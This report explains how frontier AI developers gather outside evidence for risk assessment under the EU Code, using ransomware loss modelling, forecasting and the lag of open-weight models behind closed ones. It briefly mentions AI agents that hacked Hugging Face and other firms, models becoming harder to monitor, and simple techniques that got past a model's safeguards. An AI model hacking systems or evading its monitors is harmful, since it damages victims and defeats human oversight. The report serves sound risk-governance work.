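# Model-Independent Information and Forecasting in Frontier AI Risk Assessment

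## What model-independent information is and why testing the model is not enough

Model-independent information is evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) model's risks that does not come from testing that model. It includes market analyses, scientific literature, records of past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, use it alongside model evaluations, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has when people use it.

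The term "model-independent information" comes from the European Union. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice, released on 10 July 2025, offers them one way to do so. In their chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments on safety and security for these developers. This report calls the chapter "the Code" and a developer that signs it a "signatory". The official text is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

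The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Signatories must always consider four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

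### Capability is not risk

Suppose a developer tests a new model on simulated company networks, and the model, working alone, breaks into six out of ten. Even if the test is sound and the score is accurate, the developer cannot work out from the score how many more companies attackers will break into next year. That increase depends on how many attempts attackers make on real networks, how often they succeed with the tools they already have, and how often they would succeed with the new model against companies that patch their software and watch for intruders.

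If the number of attempts stays the same, the model adds N × (q₁ − q₀) successful break-ins a year, where N is the number of attempts per year, q₀ is the success rate with existing tools and q₁ is the success rate with the model. With the same test score of six out of ten, the model could add 4 break-ins a year if there are 200 attempts and the success rate rises from 10% to 12%, or 500 if there are 5,000 attempts and the rate rises from 2% to 12%.

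The number of attempts may also rise, because a model that makes attacks easier can draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts in the milder case grew from 200 to 2,000, there would be 220 extra break-ins instead of 4 (2,000 × 12% minus 200 × 10%). These figures also leave out victims' losses from each break-in.

The difference between q₁ and q₀ is one form of uplift, the increase in an actor's success, speed or scale that comes from using an AI model. Evaluators can measure some of it directly with a human uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a second group attempts it without. But the result depends on what the second group is allowed to use. If a rival model of similar strength is already on the market and the second group can't use it, the study will overstate what the new model adds.

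The Code's drafters included this point in the text. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and a capability is neither. In an appendix on the sources of systemic risk, Samwald and colleagues list the model's capabilities and propensities, but also the number of users and the vulnerability of the environment the model affects. They also list the balance between attack and defence, including the number, ability and motivation of potential malicious actors, which testing the model cannot reveal.

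Testing the model is sometimes nearly enough to assess the risk. A model that cannot help with any step of an attack adds nothing to it, however many attackers there are. The Code therefore has a lighter route for a model that scores no higher than an accepted "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks. The signatory must still first check that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and that check uses evidence from outside the model. The route also becomes unavailable as models improve, and once a model scores well on dangerous tasks, its developer needs information about the world to judge how much the score matters.

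When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they generally use risk tiers, which many developers call capability thresholds. These are predefined levels of model capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Under the Code, the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and signatories may add risk estimates. Capability is not the same as risk, but a developer can measure it before release, while the number of future attackers is always uncertain. Deciding where to set a tier still requires a judgement about the outside world. A tier at "helps a novice through the hardest step" makes sense only if novices would try and if that step is what stops them today. If either fact changes, the tier no longer marks the same level of danger, even though the model has not changed. The Code also requires signatories to base the decision on everything the risk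 analysis has gathered, not on the tier alone.

### The five activities of Commitment 3

The analysis itself falls under Commitment 3. It starts from risk scenarios, which are concrete accounts of how a model could lead to harm, step by step. Signatories write these beforehand, under Commitment 2, and for each systemic risk they then do five things:

1. They gather model-independent information (Measure 3.1). For the network example, this means finding out who attacks companies, with which tools and how often.
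2. They evaluate the model (Measure 3.2), including with open-ended testing that might reveal behaviour nobody had thought to look for.
3. They model the risk (Measure 3.3), building on the scenarios to lay out the pathways from the model to the harm.
4. They estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). A number is not compulsory: a rating such as "moderate" is an acceptable format, and so is a probability distribution.
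5. They monitor the model after release (Measure 3.5), through user feedback, bug bounties, outside researchers and similar channels.

The activities need not follow the numbered order. They may overlap, and signatories may have to repeat them, for instance when monitoring uncovers a use that no scenario anticipated. Signatories must also take outside evidence into account earlier than the numbering suggests, because Commitment 2 requires them to do so when they list the risks their model might pose. If they omit a risk at that point, the omission is hard to correct later because nobody will design a test for it.

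### What Measure 3.1 requires

Measure 3.1 names eight methods. It does not assign each one to a later step, but where a method's results are useful depends largely on what information it can supply.

| Method in Measure 3.1 | What it can supply | Where the result is mainly useful |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches, including open-source intelligence | Signs of who wants to misuse models and which tools they share | List of risks; risk scenarios |
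| Literature reviews | The steps at which attackers fail today | Risk scenarios; design of evaluations |
| Market analyses, for example of other models' capabilities | What an attacker could use instead | Baseline for uplift in the risk estimate |
| Reviews of training data, for example for poisoning (planted material that makes a model misbehave) | Reasons to suspect hidden behaviour | Design of evaluations |
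| Reviews of past incidents and incident databases | How often attacks happen and what they cost | Frequencies and losses in the risk model |
| Forecasts of general trends, such as algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy | How soon capabilities and costs will change | List of risks; timeline estimates; safety margins |
| Expert interviews and panels | Probabilities for steps that nobody has measured | Risk model |
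| Lay interviews, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research | Effects on ordinary people, including vulnerable groups | List of risks; estimate of severity; monitoring |

In the table, a risk model assigns numbers to the steps of a scenario and computes the expected harm. Timeline estimates forecast when a developer will have a model beyond the highest risk tier it has already reached. A safety margin is an allowance for error and change.

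Signatories must gather model-independent information, but they have some choice of methods. The Code's list of methods opens with "such as" and joins its items with "and/or", so a signatory that runs no survey has not broken the Code for that reason alone. The breadth and depth of the whole search must still be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The glossary ties "appropriate" to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. A quick web search may be enough for a remote risk, but it would be hard to defend for a model that can plan cyberattacks, when anyone can examine incident databases and rival models.

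This standard is looser than the one for testing. Evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation must all be "at least state-of-the-art", but Measure 3.1 does not use that phrase. A long appendix also covers the validity and reproducibility of evaluations, the qualifications of the staff who run them, and the time they need, which it puts at 20 business days or more in most cases. In the Model Report, the document on a model's risks and safeguards that goes to the EU's AI Office, signatories must supply all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report has no separate item for model-independent information, which falls under the general duty to describe the results of the risk analysis and whatever is needed to understand them. A signatory could therefore formally comply with thorough tests and rather thin outside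 research, and a reader of its report might find it hard to notice that the research was thin.

Under Measure 3.2, the design of evaluations "will be informed by" the model-independent information, so at least some of the research has to come before the tests. Under the appendix on evaluations, evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the relevant misusers could, which requires knowing who the misusers are and what they can afford. Evaluators must also match the tools and software that people will use with the model, including those already in use with similar models where the signatory knows of them. To show that a result holds outside the laboratory, a developer may document how the test environment differs from the real one, which also requires knowledge of the real one. In the network example, the developer would have to find out how well typical companies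 defend themselves before building the simulated networks. To check whether a signatory took the duty seriously, an inspector could ask which feature of a test would have been different without the outside research.

The Code's recitals, which are introductory principles that guide how to read the commitments, include a precautionary one for risks where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. In it, the signatories recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates and the course of research and development when they identify risks. They can therefore list a risk that no current model poses if trends point towards it. The recital does not specify how far ahead to look or which trends to trust, and a recital is weaker than a measure.

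### Where the category blurs

Samwald and colleagues define model-independent information as information "not tied to a specific model" that can inform risk work across several models. Some of their examples fit this definition poorly. A review of training data covers the data of particular models, often the one being assessed, and a market analysis covers specific rival products. Incident records are also hard to classify. Measure 3.1 includes them as historical data, but Commitment 2 lists information about "similar models", including their serious incidents and near misses, separately from model-independent information, so a report of an attack using a rival's model could go under either heading.

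In practice, the label for evidence near the boundary matters less than making someone responsible for it and counting each incident only once. If one team handles "outside research" and another handles "the model", each can assume that the other is covering this evidence. The same incident can also be counted twice, once as part of a historical frequency and again as a monitoring finding. The broader definition of model-independent information, as evidence that does not come from testing the model under assessment, avoids most of these problems.

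### The legal position in December 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. The Act's obligations apply whether or not a developer signs, and those outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. Following the Code counts in a signatory's favour but does not conclusively prove compliance.

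The AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose AI, has enforced these obligations since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, access models to run its own evaluations, require measures to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, adds that the Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and that developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

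The Office first used its powers three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered how developers protect models against theft, give external evaluators access, handle safety recommendations from outside, and monitor models in use. Her account there did not include market analyses, incident reviews or forecasts.

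In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which concerns a general trend as much as any one product. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal probes could open that month over AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face and three other firms.

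The Office probably cannot check anyone's outside research very closely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. So small a unit can hardly repeat the market and incident research behind every model, so it will depend on what developers write down. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that developers choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This is slightly overstated for signatories, because Measure 10.1 obliges them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the Office on request, though the Office has to know what to ask for.

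American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires published safety protocols, and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law has a counterpart to Measure 3.1, the European Code's requirement to gather evidence from outside the model. Developers can still cover several regimes with one document. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

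## Deciding what to find out

Outside research could continue indefinitely, so a developer has to decide early which facts it needs, starting with its risk scenarios. Every step of a scenario depends on something about the world. The developer can look this up if it is already settled, such as how many ransomware groups were active last year, or forecast it if it is still open, such as how many will be active a year after release.

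### How developers choose risks and scenarios

Industry guidance reserves safety frameworks for extreme risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice at member companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists four features of such risks: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools offer, the harm is severe and large (for example, tens of billions of dollars of damage), there is a credible pathway to the harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. Judging the first feature takes some market research on existing tools. To develop scenarios, the Forum advises working both backwards from a catastrophe and forwards from a capability.

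Developers publish little about how they apply such criteria. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared developers' frameworks in force in autumn 2025. Anthropic cited commissioned reports, domain experts and forecasters. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and traced their causes. Google DeepMind cited "early research" and described no formal method. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained no list of risk scenarios, so an outsider could not tell which facts these companies had set out to find.

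SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published a more explicit procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine types of attacker, target and attack method, which gives 560 combinations for cyber offence alone. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cut these down to nine. They favoured attacks that are common in historical data, realistic, likely to benefit from AI and different from one another. Favouring common attacks provides data to work with, but it tends to exclude attacks that nobody has tried yet. The team accepts that entirely new threats need another approach. A developer that copies the procedure should probably keep at least one unprecedented scenario.

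### Splitting a ransomware scenario into four quantities

One of the nine scenarios is ransomware against mid-sized organisations (75 to 250 employees). A criminal group of about ten people rents its ransomware from a larger operator. The group breaks in through unpatched internet-facing software, copies confidential files, encrypts the victim's systems and demands payment. A single attack causes far too little damage to meet the Forum's severity test, and only a large number together would meet it. The scenario is still useful for learning because more evidence exists about ransomware than about most AI risks.

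The expected yearly loss depends on four quantities, which a risk model later multiplies together.

| Quantity | Sources that can inform it | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Active groups that attack organisations of this size | Incident data: trackers of ransomware groups, police records. Experts: who might enter the business | Groups split and change names. Trackers see mainly the groups that publish their victims' names |
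| Attempts per group per year (an exploit launched at a chosen target; a scan does not count) | Literature: how long an intrusion takes. Incident data: court cases. Market: prices of tools and stolen access | Failed attempts rarely become public. Some counts include every scan or phishing email |
| Chance of success per attempt (files copied and systems encrypted) | Literature: which defences stop attackers. Evaluations: what the model adds. Market: what rival models already add. Experts: steps that nobody has measured | Test networks may have no defenders watching. Experts may picture different attacks |
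| Loss per success (ransom plus recovery) | Incident data: victim surveys, insurance claims, traced payments | Surveys may ask only about the worst attack. A few huge payments pull up the mean |

The developer needs two values for each quantity, one for a world without the new model and one for a world with it. Incident data mostly inform the first value, while evaluations and experts inform how much the model would change it. As in an uplift study, the world without the model must include the AI tools that criminals already have. Murray and colleagues instead used a baseline with negligible use of AI, drawing on statistics from the preceding two or three years. That baseline suits a study of what AI as a whole adds, but not a decision on releasing one more model at the end of 2026.

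Some quantities need to be split further. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided the attack into nine steps that can each fail, from getting in to encrypting the files. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But Murray and colleagues warn in their methods paper that experts may imagine a different attack at each step, so that the combined estimate describes no real attack. They advise against splitting a step when there is data on its outcome but not on its inner workings.

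The four quantities can also share assumptions. To estimate attempts, Murray and colleagues took three or four known successes per person per year, assumed that one attempt in ten succeeds, and arrived at 350 attempts a year for a group of ten. With their step-by-step estimate of the success rate, 6.4%, the same method would give about 550. They settled on 200, mainly because ten people could hardly manage more. Anyone who later revises the success rate needs to know that the estimated number of attempts partly depends on it.

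### Ranking the gaps

No team can research everything in the table equally well before a release. One simple way to rank the gaps is to ask which unknowns could change the decision if their values varied within a plausible range.

Suppose a developer would limit its model's cyber functions to vetted customers if it expected the model to raise ransomware losses by more than 25%. Its best guesses for the quantities in the estimate, invented here for illustration, imply a rise of about 12%. The team then raises one quantity at a time to the top of its plausible range, keeping the others at their best guesses.

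| Quantity | Best guess of the rise | Plausible range | Rise in losses at the top of the range | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active groups | 5% | 0–40% | 50% | Yes |
| Attempts per group | 2% | 0–10% | 21% | No |
| Chance of success | 5% | 0–15% | 23% | No |
| Loss per success | 0% | 0–5% | 18% | No |

The team should therefore first find out how many new groups the model would draw in. It should also vary the estimates two at a time, because the rise would reach 33% if attempts and success were both at the top of their ranges.

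The ranking depends on how the developer expresses its limit. If the limit is in per cent, the number of groups active today cancels out, so research into it would be wasted. If the limit is in dollars, that number could matter most, since Murray and colleagues put it anywhere between 1 and 40. They also found that the four quantities contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total. This does not establish which quantities could change the decision, because even a very uncertain quantity will not change it if its whole range lies on one side of the limit.

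Once the developer knows which gaps could change the decision, it can consider the cost and time needed to narrow them. A gap that would change the decision should go to the top of the list if a week of interviews could narrow it. If no research could narrow it before release, the developer has to allow for it in the safety margin. A quick search is enough for gaps that can't change the decision. This fits the recitals of the Code, which accept a less advanced method where it is enough to rule out a systemic risk conclusively.

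### Writing questions that have a definite answer

Many of the important gaps concern the future, and a forecast can't be clearer than the question it answers. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean that the self-driving car company announces a plan, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

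A usable question specifies the event, the date, the source that will determine the answer and how to treat edge cases. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a public forecasting platform, recommend using figures that a reliable body publishes regularly, with a fallback in case it stops publishing them. They also recommend a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could give a definite answer. "Will AI make ransomware worse?" fails this test, but "How many ransomware groups will tracker T list with at least one new victim in 2027?" passes if the question names the tracker and specifies how to treat a group that changes its name. The choice of tracker matters because counts differ. Among the counts for 2024 that Murray and colleagues collected, one had 68 groups and another had 95.

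Even a precise question can resolve for reasons unrelated to what it was meant to measure. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists these "spurious resolutions" among the common failures. The question about the number of ransomware groups could fail in this way. After police disrupted the large ransomware operation LockBit in 2024, the number of groups that listed victims rose from 43 to 68. A forecaster could correctly predict another such rise without learning anything about AI. A second question, about how many groups have no known link to earlier ones, would come closer to what the developer wants to know.

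*Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that long horizons make questions harder to specify, because definitions and sources have more time to break down. It also describes a dispute over what it means for a restaurant to "regularly sell" something, which an arbiter had to settle. It is better to name the arbiter at the start.

Developers' own thresholds often fail the clairvoyance test. One example is OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for making a known biological or chemical weapon. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, proposes a comparison in which a non-expert succeeds with the model and a matched non-expert fails without it in the same time. This is much clearer, but one pair of people is weak evidence, and the proposal doesn't specify whether the second person may use a rival model.

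For ransomware, a developer could turn "the model gives meaningful uplift to attackers" into this question:

> Will a randomised study published between 1 January and 30 June 2027 find that people with model M gain administrator control of a simulated company network at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than people without it?

The fine print would read:

- Each group has at least 90 IT workers with no experience of attacking networks. Each person works alone for five days.
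- Everyone may use any tool or AI model on public sale on 1 January 2027. One group also has M, with its safeguards switched off.
- An outside evaluator, named in the question, reports both rates. The first published report counts, and people who drop out count as failures.
- If no such report appears by 23:59 UTC on 30 June, the question is void.

The last rule is needed because, if a missing study counted as "no", a low forecast could mean either that the model helps little or that the evaluator is running late.

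The 20-point figure is a compromise. In the ranking example, a relative rise of about 17% in the chance of success would push losses past the limit if the other guesses stayed the same. If 30% of the comparison group succeed, that is a rise to 35%, which a study would need roughly 1,400 people per group to detect reliably. Detecting a rise to 50% takes only about 90 per group. After a "no", the uplift could therefore still be large enough to matter, and the developer would need other evidence to rule that out.

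### Grading sources and keeping a log

Sources on the same quantity often disagree. To estimate the average ransom, Murray and colleagues started from a survey by the security company Sophos, in which firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million paid $106,000 on average. They treated this figure as a median and multiplied it by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey, which gave a mean of $550,000. Sophos reported that at least 56% of victims pay, while two other companies, Chainalysis and Coveware, reported about 30%. The team used 30%, partly because Sophos seemed to have asked about each victim's worst attack.

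So they trusted Sophos on the size of payments and overruled it on how often victims pay, although the same survey question could inflate both figures. They relied on Sophos because it "is understood to be a reliable source". Grading each claim would have been more informative than grading the company. Intelligence services often grade sources and claims separately. NATO's system, for example, uses a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

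It also helps to check exactly what a source counted. One article in the team's collection reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. The team calculated that this would be about 160,000 attempts for every person in the ransomware business, so the figure probably includes automated scans or emails.

Grades are of little use if nobody can trace them later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) recommends that a risk register record the scope, assumptions, methods and version changes. For outside evidence, a log should also give the period the data cover, the search date and the search terms. The average payment to partners of the ransomware group LockBit was about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, so an undated figure could be wrong by a factor of six. The log should also include searches that found nothing, or a colleague will repeat them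 or assume that nobody looked.

A second person should check the entries, and a developer can test whether the checking works. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind those three. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it is easy to repeat.

### Collecting only what is easy to count

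Even a careful log can fill up with information that is easy to collect, such as benchmark scores and published incidents, and leave out what is hard to observe, such as failed attacks, the plans of people who have not yet attacked anyone, and the reactions of defenders. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so their cases may be the ones that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe. They also find that many companies' frameworks focus more on what models can do than on how people will deploy them.

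The ransomware study has the same problem. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), so they used tests of technical hacking instead. They modelled attackers' use of AI in detail but left out new defences, because they thought attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They state both limitations, so readers can allow for them.

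One precaution is to list the quantities before searching, and to keep a row for each even when the search finds nothing. In the ranking example, the decision depends on the row for new groups, even though that row might contain only a wide range and the note "no data, two experts' guesses", and look weak beside a page of benchmark scores.

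## Using market information: rival models, open weights, prices and investment

A market analysis supplies the baseline for the ransomware estimate. It covers what rival models can already do, what they cost, how well their safeguards hold and how widely people use them.

### What attackers can already use

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the most useful comparisons of open-weight and closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 70 short cyber tasks and several simulated company networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model available only through interfaces its developer controls. The simulated networks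 had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence of which models are equally capable than of how often a real attack would succeed.

In the same tests, a run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. An attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help only if failures are partly due to chance. If each run independently had a 1% chance of success, 71 runs would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, but repetition doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

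The cost of AI is probably not much of an obstacle for an established criminal group. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. This cost about $1,000 per Firefox release, while Murray and colleagues estimate the average ransom at $550,000.

A rival model is a poorer substitute if it refuses to help. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. They published this for Anthropic, which makes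 Claude and benefits from the comparison. But the weakness of open models' safeguards is not really in dispute, because people with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards.

Usage is the hardest to establish. Companies that host a model can count the customers who use it, but copies run on private machines leave no such record, and download counts don't distinguish hobbyists from extortion groups. A developer may have to estimate criminal use from forums and court cases, with a wide range.

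### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the risk the model would pose if nothing comparable existed. If L(S) is the expected yearly loss when the set of models S is available, the marginal risk of a model m is L(S with m) − L(S), and its absolute risk is L(m alone) − L(no such models).

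Suppose that attackers cause losses of $100 million a year without AI. Any one of three equally capable models would raise this to $140 million, any two to $142 million, and all three to $144 million. With all three available, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds only $2 million, although together they add $44 million. Losses would fall by $2 million if one developer withdrew its model, and by the full $44 million only if all three did.

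The argument for using marginal risk is that a developer controls only its own release, so withholding the third model would prevent little harm and deny defenders a useful tool. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied this reasoning in June to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits on its own.

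Uren's premise was premature. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The gap to that spring's closed models then closed within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot had matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks by November. A claim that equivalent models are "already available" therefore needs to specify a date and name a model.

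The objection to this reasoning is that every developer can use it in turn. Suppose developers take turns releasing models, each new model raises expected losses by 5% over the previous level, and each developer tolerates a 5% rise. After ten releases, expected losses are 63% higher, though no developer has exceeded the limit. No single assessment would show this total increase, because each one starts from a baseline that includes the previous releases.

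Marginal risk is the better guide to what one release will change, provided the baseline is estimated honestly. But it does not show whether the total risk is acceptable, so an assessment should state both. Total risk is also hard to observe. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But more disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and Lambert takes the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working.

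The Code leans towards assessing absolute risk. It sets lighter requirements for a model that is no more capable than a safe reference model, but the reference model's risks must be acceptable, so a developer does not qualify just by matching a dangerous rival.

### Framework clauses on rivals' releases

Several developers' safety frameworks account for marginal risk. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a model with a dangerous level of capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

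The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has released open weights, because users can strip out that model's safeguards, and almost any safeguard is more protective than that. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. It states that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's tiers depend partly on whether a model's contribution to a threat is unique. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the July 2025 version, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario, and would withhold one that gave significant uplift but was not unique. A rival's release could therefore move a model out of the top tier even if the model itself did not change. The Frontier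 Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls limits of this kind outcome-based thresholds.

Anthropic has moved furthest from its original position. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. When Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, TIME reported that it promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The promise to delay therefore depends on the company's lead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company also publishes regular risk reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible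 Scaling Policy v3*, these are meant to give a candid account of the overall risk, including cases where a model poses absolute risk but adds little marginal risk.

Under such clauses, a market analysis can directly change a model's safeguards, and the developer doing the analysis has an interest in finding that a rival has caught up. Whether a rival appears to have caught up can depend on the test. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on its simulated networks. Before a developer relaxes any safeguards, someone outside the release team should confirm that the rival model is comparable on the tests that define the tier.

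### How long access controls protect

A developer can restrict a closed model to vetted customers, monitor its use and ban people who misuse it. These controls become much less effective once an open-weight model with similar abilities is released, because attackers can switch to it and nobody can recall it. The open-weight lag, which is the time open models take to match closed ones, therefore limits how long the controls provide much protection.

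Two estimates from late 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ by a factor of about two. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate of six to seven months on an index that combines cybersecurity benchmarks. GLM-5.3, the best open model in mid-October, scored 160 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By October the best closed models had reached 171.

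In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index instead. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

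| Estimate | Models and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry and Lee, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
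| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated networks | About 5 months at release |

Timing explains part of the difference, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Lee and Barry published their estimate. But the subject of the tests probably matters more. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on general benchmarks when its weights came out, and about five months behind on AISI's simulated attacks. Open models may also do better on tests that their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Some scores in Epoch AI's cyber index come from only a few tests, so a difference of a month or so could be noise.

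The trend is also unclear. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has shrunk from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

A developer should use the lag for the risk it is assessing. Suppose unrestricted access to a new model would lead to 60 extra break-ins a month. Restricting the model would prevent about 360 break-ins if an open equivalent appeared after six months, but only 180 if one appeared after three. For cyber risk, Raschka's three months is probably too pessimistic. AISI's lower figure of four months would be a cautious basis for planning, because defenders who expect seven months will not have finished their work if an open equivalent appears after four.

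Mythos Preview allows a rough check of the estimated lag of four to seven months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, which implied an open equivalent between August and November. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had reached similar abilities by September, five months later, although it scored five points lower on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. Both dates fell within the range, even though AISI had warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that spring's large jumps.

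Defenders' work during the lag can continue to protect users after it ends. With early access to Mythos Preview, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But users are protected only once they install the fixes, and the Firefox exploits came from fixes that users had not yet received. The lag therefore has to be long enough to distribute and install patches as well as to find the flaws.

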